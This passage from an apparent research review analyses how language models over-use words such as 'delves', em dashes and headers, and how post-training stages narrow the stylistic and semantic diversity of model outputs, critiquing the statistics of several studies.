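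$$r = \frac{p}{q}, \qquad \delta = p - q$$

The ratio $r$ highlights rare words, while the gap $\delta$ highlights common ones. A rise from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts gives a ratio of 10 and a gap of 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. In 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28.0 and "underscores" had 13.8, while "potential" had a gap of 5.2 points and "crucial" had 3.7. Kobak and colleagues included only words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024, which is over 100 abstracts a year.

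Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, give both measures for every word. They compared two years of articles from the publisher MDPI, searching the full text of more than 230,000 articles from each year.

| Word | Articles in 2021 | Articles in 2025 | Ratio | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Underscores" | 0.8% | 22.8% | 28.9 | +22.0 |
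| "Enhance" | 28.1% | 65.3% | 2.3 | +37.2 |
| "Robust" | 16.7% | 41.8% | 2.5 | +25.1 |
| "Navigate" | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.5 | +2.9 |
| "Delve" | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.6 | +1.7 |
| "Moreover" | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.5 | −1.9 |

By ratio, "underscores" changed far more than "enhance". By gap, "enhance" changed more, and its ratio could never have been high because a word already in 28.1% of articles can't become more than 3.6 times as common. The ratio for "underscores" is also much better founded than the one for headers, since 0.8% of the 2021 articles is about 1,900. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*

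(2026) also reports an interval for each word's ratio and another for its gap, so readers can see how uncertain both are.

A high ratio doesn't show that a language model is the cause. In Kobak and colleagues' data, "ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" had one of 40.4 in 2017, higher than that of "delves". During the COVID pandemic, ratios passed 1,000 as authors took up words that hardly anyone had used before. The year 2024 differed because almost all of its excess words were style words, whereas those of the pandemic were almost all subject words, such as "remdesivir".

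These studies measure a mixture of texts, because many authors don't use a language model. If a share $\beta$ of abstracts has passed through one, and a word is $A$ times as common in those abstracts as expected, then

$$r = (1-\beta) + \beta A, \qquad A = 1 + \frac{r-1}{\beta}$$

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates $\beta$ at 31% for 2024 abstracts in PubMed Central, a collection of open-access papers. With that value and a ratio of 28, "delves" would be about 88 times as common as expected in the abstracts that a model had written or edited. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different collections and the formula assumes that vocabulary in the other abstracts followed the old trend. But all these texts are biomedical abstracts, so a change of register can't explain the result.

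### Em dashes

Mahapatra reports that 13 models use em dashes at 18.4% of the baseline rate on average, although many readers regard the em dash as a sign of machine writing. GPT-4o mini has the highest ratio, 129%, and accounts for more than half of that average. The other twelve models average about 9%.

*The Last Fingerprint* measured em dash rates in early 2026 and compared them with the average in eight published human essays, 3.23 per 1,000 words. The table below divides its measurements by three baselines. Assuming that 1,000 tokens are about 750 words, Mahapatra's corpus rates are 0.51 em dashes per 1,000 words for the Pile and 0.99 for Dolma.

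| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Ratio to essays | Ratio to Dolma | Ratio to the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 3.3 | 11 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.16 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 uses em dashes less often than the essays do but more often than either corpus. There are only eight essays, and they range from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so choosing a different eight could have reversed the result for most of these models. Trott argues more generally in *Language models and language change* that there is no average human, and that any such comparison depends on how representative both samples are.

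The model's own rate is uncertain too. Mahapatra's figures imply that GPT-4o mini used about 0.65 em dashes per 1,000 words, less than a sixth of the rate in the table. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio was no higher, so its rate can't have been higher either, yet *The Last Fingerprint* found 7.51 per 1,000 words. The prompts and sampling settings differed, but both studies asked for expository essays. Differences this large make Mahapatra's finding of under-use doubtful for these two models, though it is secure for the Llama models.

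Rates also change between model versions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used more than seven times as many em dashes as its later GPT-5.4. Rates can also vary between runs of the same version. In a second test, GPT-5.4 used only 0.75 em dashes per 1,000 words. Any report of an em dash ratio should therefore include the model version and date as well as the baseline.

The human baseline is also moving. Czuma counted em dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a server for health research that keeps the original punctuation. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.23% of these sections had at least one. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The share barely changed in acknowledgements and data statements, which authors have less reason to polish with a model. Czuma can't show that language models caused the rise, though the timing is consistent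 with that. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a similar rise in press releases from the US Congress.

If 80% of the Discussion sections a model writes contained an em dash, the em dash's amplification ratio would be 19 against the preprints from before ChatGPT and 4 against those from 2025. Recent text is a misleading baseline because models wrote some of it, but old text becomes less representative as people change how they write. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may adopt language models' vocabulary or deliberately avoid it, and that it is unclear which effect is stronger.

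Use of the best-known words is also changing. In Thelwall and Kousha's data, "delve" appeared in 0.5% of articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Of their 80 terms, 30 became less common in the last year, so a ratio from 2024 may already be out of date.

### Over-use without a measure of spread

Many of Mahapatra's results hold up in direction but not in size. Replacing the Pile's semicolon rate with Dolma's raises the models' average from 3.2% of the baseline to about 20%, still clear under-use. OLMo-Instruct's ratio for "in conclusion" falls from 24,791% to about 8,100% when the baseline is the Pile, still 81 times the human rate. "Robust", "navigate" and "delve" have also become more common in journal articles, by smaller factors. "Moreover" and "furthermore" have become about half as common there, and the group of formal words that includes them is slightly under-used in Mahapatra's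 counts. Results from different corpora and methods thus consistently show that models favour some features and neglect others, but the sizes vary too much to support a claim that a feature is 30 or 169 times too frequent.

Even with these corrections, the ratio does not measure variety. As with the invented hundred documents, an average can rise while the outputs become more varied. Mahapatra publishes a standard deviation for each feature in the human corpora. Large values make an unusual average less remarkable, though Mahapatra cites them as evidence that the models' departures from the baseline are genuine. OLMo-Instruct's header rate is about 1.3 standard deviations above Dolma's average and only 0.03 above the Pile's. These differences look far less extreme than 209,675%, although the standard deviation is a rough measure for a feature that most documents lack.

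The preprint has no matching standard deviations for the 13 models. They would be easy to calculate, since Mahapatra already has dozens of outputs from each model for every prompt. A direct test for narrowing would compare how much header use varies among a model's answers to one prompt with how much it varies among human essays on the same subject.

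## Whether the distinctive style appears before or during post-training

If post-training creates the exaggerated style, a base model should not show it when given the same prompts. Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not cause the style and that developers can't fix it during fine-tuning.

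| Pair | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, instruction-tuned | Change | p-value | Features off by more than 10%, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 | 18, 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 | 20, 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 | 20, 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 | 17, 18 |

Each mean ratio is the average of a model's 24 amplification ratios. Three of the four means rose, one of them thirteenfold. Mahapatra compared version 0.3 of the Mistral base model with version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned one, so that pair is not properly matched.

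### Why the test can't show that nothing changed

A p-value above 0.25 means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a very large one. A test is good evidence that an effect is absent only if it would probably have detected the effect, and this test probably would not have. Mahapatra doesn't name the test, but the published values look like those of a t-test across the 24 features, which divides the average change by its standard error.

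Suppose post-training changes one of the 24 ratios by an amount $M$ and leaves the other 23 alone. The mean change $\bar d$, its standard deviation $s$ and the test statistic $t$ are then

$$\bar d = \frac{M}{24}, \qquad s = \frac{M}{\sqrt{24}}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{24}} = 1$$

$M$ cancels, so $t$ is 1 and the p-value is about 0.33, which is not significant, however large the change is. OLMo-Instruct is close to this case because its 24 ratios sum to 2,510, and headers account for 2,097 of that. The published p-value of 0.26 corresponds to a $t$ of about 1.15.

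The outputs would be a much better test, since Mahapatra has 1,000 from each model. At an average length of 300 tokens per output, OLMo-Instruct wrote about 260 headers. The base model wrote at most about 12, because none of its ratios was above 98.98. The rise of at least 21 times doesn't depend on the 13 headers in the Dolma sample, because both models' ratios use the same baseline, which cancels when we divide one by the other. Comparing the header counts would easily detect the difference, unless nearly all the headers came from a few outputs.

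Llama 3.1 8B is the only pair whose mean ratio fell, and the fall depends on one phrase, "delve into". The base model's ratio for it was 177.59, and the Pile sample contains the phrase only about 18 times. Without it, the base model's mean drops from 12.39 to about 5.2. The instruction-tuned model's mean is at least 7.3 whichever feature we leave out, so without "delve into" this pair would rise too. Removing a feature after seeing the results is not a valid test, but it shows that the 14% fall means little.

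The geometric mean of the four changes is an increase by a factor of 2.9, but four pairs are too few to establish a general effect. Even if all four had risen, a sign test, which counts only rises and falls, would have given a p-value of 0.125.

### What base models already do

The base models themselves give better support for Mahapatra's claim. The four base models in these pairs had 17 to 20 of the 24 features outside the 10% tolerance, and base Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ratio for "delve into" of all 13 models. Much of the departure from the corpus therefore exists before post-training. Some of it is context shift, since a base model that continues a request for an essay may well write exposition. It may also continue with more essay questions, which would add numbered lists unrelated to an assistant's style.

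Recent base models may also have learned the style from assistants. The OLMo and Llama base models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, when the web already contained a lot of chatbot text, and developers can also add question-and-answer data to a base model's training data. A model trained on such text could reproduce the style when a prompt looks like a request to a chatbot. The style would still come from post-training, but from that of earlier models. Mahapatra doesn't test this, and the four pairs can't rule it out.

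Pythia-410M is the closest to a control because it was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. It deviates least of the 13 models, with a mean ratio of 1.13 and a highest ratio of 6.25. But it is also the smallest model in the study, and the Pile is its actual training corpus, while for the Llama and Mistral models it is only a stand-in. Although Pythia's mean ratio is close to 1, 15 of its 24 features still fell outside the tolerance.

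Another of Mahapatra's results suggests that assistant-like text isn't necessary for every stock word. For the experiment on spreading out next-token probabilities, Mahapatra trained a Pythia-410M on part of the Pile as a control. It used "landscape" 19 times as often as the baseline, with no ChatGPT text in its training data and no post-training. The figure needs checking, because that ratio alone would bring the mean over 24 features to 0.79, but Mahapatra reports 0.63. If it is correct, expository prompts are enough to produce at least one of the words that readers associate with chatbots. A cleaner test would be to train two identical models, one on web text from before ChatGPT's release and one on web text from after it, and give both the same prompts.

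Base models can also have less varied grammar than people. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites earlier work that found more varied grammar but less varied vocabulary in human news articles than in articles by models without instruction tuning. It also notes that there is little research on how instruction tuning and RLHF affect grammatical diversity. Its own comparison is between older base models and newer instruction-tuned ones, so any difference could come from the model generation, the kind of training, or both.

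### One model at four stages

A better way to tell when the change happens is to follow a single model through training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with four versions of OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They collected 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing website. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had each version write five continuations, at temperature 1.2 and top-p 0.95. The rest of the original story served as the human comparison.

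One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. If $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring sentences, the unevenness of a text is

$$CV = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } d}{\text{mean of } d}$$

A story that stays with one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another has a high value, and one that moves in equal steps has a low value. Li and colleagues also computed embeddings that represent style rather than content, and measured how much these varied from story to story. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

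| Text | Mean unevenness | Below human | Range covering the middle 90% of texts | Style variance across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.104 | | 0.063 to 0.162 | 1 |
| Base | 0.096 | 8.0% | 0.027 to 0.188 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 15.1% | 0.052 to 0.146 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 22.2% | 0.056 to 0.108 | 0.49 |
| Final | 0.081 | 22.2% | 0.056 to 0.108 | 0.52 |

The falls of 8.0%, 15.1% and 22.2% are shifts in the average of something measured within each text, while the range shows whether the texts also became more alike. Base continuations differed from one another more than human ones did, but after DPO the range was about half the human range. So the base model's average had shifted a little without its range narrowing, and post-training shifted the average further and narrowed the range.

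In the final model's texts, the average distance between neighbouring sentences was slightly higher than in human texts (1.167 against 1.133), but its standard deviation was lower (0.095 against 0.117). Human texts were more uneven than shuffled versions of themselves by 0.023, and the final model's texts by only 0.005, so the model's texts lacked most of the unevenness that sentence order adds to human texts.

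How much of the fall in unevenness comes from post-training depends on where the story was cut. Given 40% of the story, the base model was almost as uneven as people (0.106 against 0.107), and the final model was well below them, at 0.083. Given 90%, the base model was already at 0.075, and the final model was slightly higher, at 0.078. Late cuts leave short endings, and the base model's continuations were short anyway, so its figures for late cuts are based on few sentences.

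The base model's style variance, at six times the human level, is probably too high for a similar reason. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while people's averaged 56 sentences of about 16 words. Sentences that long suggest that some of the text was barely coherent, which a temperature of 1.2 would encourage. When Li and colleagues estimated the variance as if every continuation had eight sentences, the base model's figure fell to 2.50 times the human level. The figures for later versions also fell, to 0.44 after SFT and 0.29 for the final model, so variance still narrows after the base model.

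### The instruction in the prompt

The step from base to SFT also changes the format of the prompt. The base model saw only the unfinished story. The other versions saw a chat template with an instruction to continue the story in the same style and voice, to a given length. Li and colleagues therefore ran the base model again with the instruction added as plain text. They recomputed the figures for this comparison, which is why some differ from those above:

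| *New Yorker* continuations | Unevenness | Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity | Style variance (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.101 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Base, story only | 0.093 | 79.0% | 3.02 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.100 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| SFT | 0.086 | 36.5% | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.079 | 22.0% | 0.34 |
| Final | 0.079 | 20.7% | 0.37 |

The instruction cut the style variance from 3.02 to 0.70, a factor of 4.3, without changing the model's weights. All of post-training reduced it by a further factor of 1.9. The narrowing between the raw base model and the final one was therefore mostly due to the prompt, though comparing only those two models would make it look like an effect of post-training. On the other two sets of stories, the instruction hardly changed the base model's style variance.

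Unevenness is different because the base model, when given the instruction, came very close to the human average. The prompt therefore can't explain why the later versions fell below it. This is good evidence against the claim that post-training doesn't change style, although it concerns fiction and an aspect of style that Mahapatra didn't count.

The emotional content changed most. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence, and it agreed with the reference labels about two thirds of the time when sorting sentences into four groups. The base model wrote far more conflict, surprise and curiosity than people, and the final model wrote far less than people. They report that the final model was further from people than the base model, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences, which made up 29% of the human text, 13% of the base model's and 45%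 of the final model's. Conflict made up 20% of the human text, 47% of the base model's and 8% of the final model's, so the final model was much closer to people on that measure.

Post-training also made the model less sensitive to the kind of story it was continuing. In the human texts, the share of emotionally charged sentences differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least charged of the three collections. The gap was about 46 points for the base model, 12 after SFT, 4 after DPO and 3 for the final model. Differences in style between the collections were more than 90% smaller in the final model's texts than in the human texts.

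Li and colleagues also ran a simpler check on surface features, such as the rate of commas, the average length of words and the share of dialogue markers. The variance of these features across the final model's stories was 0.73 times the human level. This shows that the narrowing isn't just an artifact of the style embeddings, but they report the figure only for the final model, so it can't be used to determine whether the diversity was lost before or during post-training.

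They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Average unevenness and the share of charged sentences fell in every comparison, though only slightly in some. Style variance fell sharply for Gemma, from 0.47 to 0.09 times the human level on *The New Yorker*, but rose in all three collections for Llama. The base models of these families were already less varied in style than people, at 0.39 to 0.82 times the human level, so OLMo's very varied base model may be unusual.

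Model size may contribute too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) finds that stories converge on generic narratives both as models get larger and after post-training. Individual stories become more like human ones, but as a set they are less varied than stories written by people.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart and colleagues looked at grammar before and after instruction tuning in *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (PNAS, 2025). According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave models 500 words of human text, asked for another 500, and counted 66 of Biber's linguistic features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("Walking home, she saw...") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier attributing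 texts to people or to one of six models was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

The base versions of Llama imitated the human texts better than the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that the distinctive style appears during post-training. Participial clauses are a useful feature to count because they don't depend on formatting. But the instruction-tuned models received a prompt about imitating the style along with the text, so this comparison may have the same prompt-format problem as the comparison between the base and SFT versions of OLMo.

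Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving both versions of a model the same prompts. They used Llama 3.2 3B, one of Mahapatra's four pairs. Each prompt contained the first half of one of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and a request to continue the article. Each version generated more than two million words.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruction-tuned, per million words | Increase |
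|---|---|---|---|
| "Nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 times |
| "Firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 times |
| "Underscore" (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 times |
| "Radar" | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 times |

Juzek and Ward found 814 words that were significantly more frequent in the instruction-tuned version. All but one were also significantly more frequent there than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Mahapatra found no significant difference between the same two models. The results differ mostly because Juzek and Ward tested each word on its own counts, while Mahapatra compared averages of 24 ratios.

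The largest increases are uncertain because a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences. "Radar" rose because several abstracts were about radar and the instruction-tuned model stayed on the subject when the base model didn't. The increase in "underscore" is more reliable, from roughly 10 occurrences to 270. The list included 28 of the 32 word forms that other researchers had identified as typical of chatbots, so the increases are not just random noise.

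Juzek and Ward then tested whether human raters could be the reason. They had the instruction-tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts and removed any version containing one of the 21 best-known chatbot words, such as "delve". From the rest they formed 30 pairs, each with one version that used many of the over-used words and one that used few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half for failing checks, rushing or not finishing. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more of the over-used words 52.4% of the time.

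Even a preference this slight can matter, according to the formula for the optimum of reward training. A reward model that captured it exactly would usually score the two versions $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.10$ apart. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, training would make the odds of the wordier version 2.6 times as high. This is much smaller than the increases of 29 or 84 times for single words, though a smaller $\beta$ would raise it.

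"Nuanced" does not fit this explanation well. It had the largest increase, yet raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when that version contained it. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the experiment and suggest that the word may have stood out as a sign of machine writing. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found hints that raters also treat "delve" differently from other over-used words. Raters who had never used a chatbot might have reacted differently.

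The comparison also can't separate preference training from SFT, because the instruction-tuned Llama had both. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning is not known to cause over-use of words. But if the people or models that wrote the example answers often used "underscore", SFT would train the model to use it without any rater comparing texts.

### Elias in the training data

The recurring stories about Elias the lighthouse keeper are a rare case in which researchers can look for a habit in the training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno generated 20,000 stories by giving five versions of the prompt "Write a story" 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" appeared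 in 51.2%.

They compared the rates with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with OLMo 3's training data, using a classifier to pick out the fiction:

| Occurrences per million words | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elias" | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| "Elara" | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| "Lighthouse" | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

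These rates make it unlikely that the base model learned the habit simply by copying chatbot stories from the web. "Elara" is slightly more common in the pre-training fiction than in the novels, which might be a trace of machine-written stories, but it is a thousandth as common there as in the generated stories. The name is about 90 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pre-training fiction.

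In the post-training data, the share of stories with at least one of the eleven words rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The paper's abstract identifies preference data as a likely source, but the body makes a weaker claim because none of these shares is anywhere near 88.3%. In absolute numbers, most of the stories are in the SFT data, which has 2,092 compared with 548 in the DPO data.

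DPO learns from the difference between an accepted answer and a rejected one, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would do little to make the model prefer lighthouses. A simple check would be to count both sides. A more direct check would be to give OLMo's base, SFT and DPO versions the same story prompts and see when Elias first becomes common.

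### What each stage contributes

Li and colleagues' run of the base model with the instruction provides a fairer starting point for dividing up the effect. For the *New Yorker* stories, the change from that run to the final model breaks down as follows:

| Share of the total change | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Charged sentences | 67% | 30% | 3% |
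| Style variance | 55% | 55% | −9% |

The share attributed to SFT is probably too high, because this step still includes the switch from a plain-text instruction to a chat template, which Yun and colleagues found can reduce diversity by itself. The split also depends on which stories are used. In the StoryStar continuations, SFT raised the style variance from 1.01 to 1.45 times the human level before DPO cut it to 0.31.

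DPO accounts for most of the loss of variety among answers to the same prompt. The style variance among five continuations of one opening was 0.83 times the raw base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times in the final model. The SFT and DPO models were given the same prompt format and wrote texts of similar length, so the drop between them is the study's best evidence that training itself reduced variety. Reinforcement learning changed this variance little, which makes sense when it rewards answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning on human preferences could have a larger effect on style.

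Mahapatra is right that post-training doesn't create the style from nothing. Base models already over-use many of the same features on expository prompts, either because of the prompts or because their training data includes chatbot text. But post-training strengthens the style considerably. After it, headers are at least 21 times as frequent in the OLMo pair, and hundreds of words are more frequent in Llama 3.2 3B. It is still unclear how much of the rise in headers and lists comes from SFT and how much from DPO, though it would be easy to count them in the public OLMo checkpoints.

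## Whether style and content narrow together

Post-training strengthens the exaggerated style, but that doesn't show whether a model's ideas have also become less varied, as the mode-collapse view predicts. A good test would measure style and content in the same outputs, but few studies come close.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of content. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. When a model reasoned before answering, they measured only the final answer.

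All 13 versions come from the same base model. The Think versions reason before they answer and the Instruct versions answer directly, but both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Six further versions, called RL-Zero, use only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity (the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt) each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

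| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8.

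The two main routes, Think and Instruct, reach almost the same end point but lose diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data. The SFT examples for Think came from only two models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Think had little diversity left to lose when it reached DPO, whereas Instruct still had a good deal.

The −38% figure for Instruct is measured against the base model, but its developers began its SFT from the Think model after that model's own SFT. This second round of SFT raised average diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the distance rose from 0.09 to 0.28, and DPO then cut it to 0.08. Broader examples seem to have restored some variety, but the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of a model using software tools, so this isn't a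 clean test of the number of sources. On WildBench, a collection of difficult user requests, the second round of SFT lowered diversity from 0.16 to 0.13.

### Wording and meaning

Semantic diversity fell on all 15 tasks in both final models. Lexical diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues measured with EAD, rose on ten tasks and fell on five in each of them. The differences are largest for open-ended requests:

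| Task | Lexical diversity: base, Think, Instruct | Semantic diversity: base, Think, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.54, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.24, 0.74, 0.70 | 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 |
| User requests (WildBench) | 0.30, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.34, 0.17, 0.12 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.51, 0.65, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.15, 0.11 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67, 0.59, 0.48 | 0.45, 0.09, 0.08 |
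| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.45, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.17, 0.05, 0.08 |

On the story prompts, both changes happened mostly during SFT, which raised Think's lexical diversity from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered its semantic diversity from 0.54 to 0.24. On many tasks, the later reinforcement learning made Think's wording a little more uniform and its meaning a little more varied. Variety of wording is therefore a poor guide to variety of meaning, at least as these measures define them.

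However, some of the rise in lexical diversity from 0.23 to 0.80 could come from less repetition within each story rather than more variety across stories. EAD pools the 16 answers and counts the different word sequences among them, so it falls when answers overlap or when a single answer repeats itself. Suppose a model writes 16 stories, each a different 15-word sentence repeated 50 times. The stories have nothing in common, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 the EAD is only about 0.02. Base models are prone to such loops, especially at low temperatures. The sampling settings explain only part of the rise, since the base model still scored only 0.36 at its recommended settings.

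The fall in semantic diversity could also overstate the loss of useful variety. A base model may drift off the subject or turn a story prompt into some other kind of text, and these failures increase the distance between its answers. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, preferred the stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's diversity on story prompts, but its stories were preferred only about half the time. So none of these models combined the base model's variety with the quality of Think and Instruct, and it's hard to say how much of the lost variety was worth having.

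Story embeddings may reflect tone and layout as well as plot. Li and colleagues found that OLMo's fictional continuations of the same opening became much more uniform in style after DPO, so if the embeddings pick up some style, the distance between them would fall even if the plots stayed equally varied. But the mean distance of 0.20 between stories is a similarity of 0.80, which is higher than the median of 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers expressing different ideas. The comparison is rough because embedding models use different scales, but it makes it unlikely that the stories kept their full range of ideas.

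For contested values, some of the fall may occur because each answer sets out both sides, a habit Lake and colleagues found in chat models. On the PRISM questions, logical diversity fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and to 0.95 for Instruct, so Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. That could reflect a real range of views or simple inconsistency. The score is crude because it compares two answers sentence by sentence in order, so answers that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated.

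### Lost errors and lost variety

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compare the mean distance among all 16 answers, $D_a$, with the mean distance among the correct ones, $D_c$. They compute $D_c$ only when at least two answers are correct. The share of the fall that remains among correct answers is

$$g = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

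They call this share genuine narrowing. On GSM8K, for example, $D_a$ fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, and $D_c$ fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. The share is 0.061 divided by 0.094, or 65%. The other 35% of the lost variety disappeared because the model made fewer mistakes.

| Task | $D_a$, base to Instruct | $D_c$, base to Instruct | Share by subtraction | Share in the paper's text |
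|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% for maths |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two right-hand columns mostly agree on the order of the tasks, but not on the amounts. The difference matters for MBPP, where one figure implies that most of the lost variety was genuine and the other that most of it was errors. The published averages for Think give 65% for MBPP, close to the Instruct figure. The 38% and the 62% also add up to 100%, so the two shares may have been swapped in the text.

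The HumanEval figure is weak for another reason. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts, so its $D_c$ covers only those problems. They are probably the easiest ones, which tend to have short and similar solutions. The final Instruct model solved 98% of the problems at least once. Comparing correct answers to a few easy problems with correct answers to almost all of them is likely to understate the narrowing. MBPP gives a fairer comparison because the base model and the Instruct model each solved a little over half of its problems. The structural diversity of the correct MBPP programs, measured in a way that ignores much of their wording, also fell, from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

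IFEval is the closest of these tasks to ordinary chat. Its prompts set conditions that a program can check, and any text that meets them counts as correct. Removing the incorrect answers therefore hardly reduces the base model's diversity. The distance between correct answers still fell by more than half, and better accuracy explains little of that drop. This is the clearest evidence in the study that content narrows even when the model could vary it and still be correct.

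The loss of variety among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy by drawing several answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already at 93% and couldn't have gained much, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and a version of RL-Zero trained on maths were each right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero version's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

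### Whether the format is responsible

A model that always reasons in the same way before answering might give similar answers just because of that reasoning. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply from the Think models with an empty reasoning section, which made them answer directly. Accuracy dropped by as much as 32 points on some tasks, but diversity stayed about the same on most of them. It rose from 0.20 to 0.25 for stories and from 0.09 to 0.10 for the PRISM questions. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and not in the format of its output.

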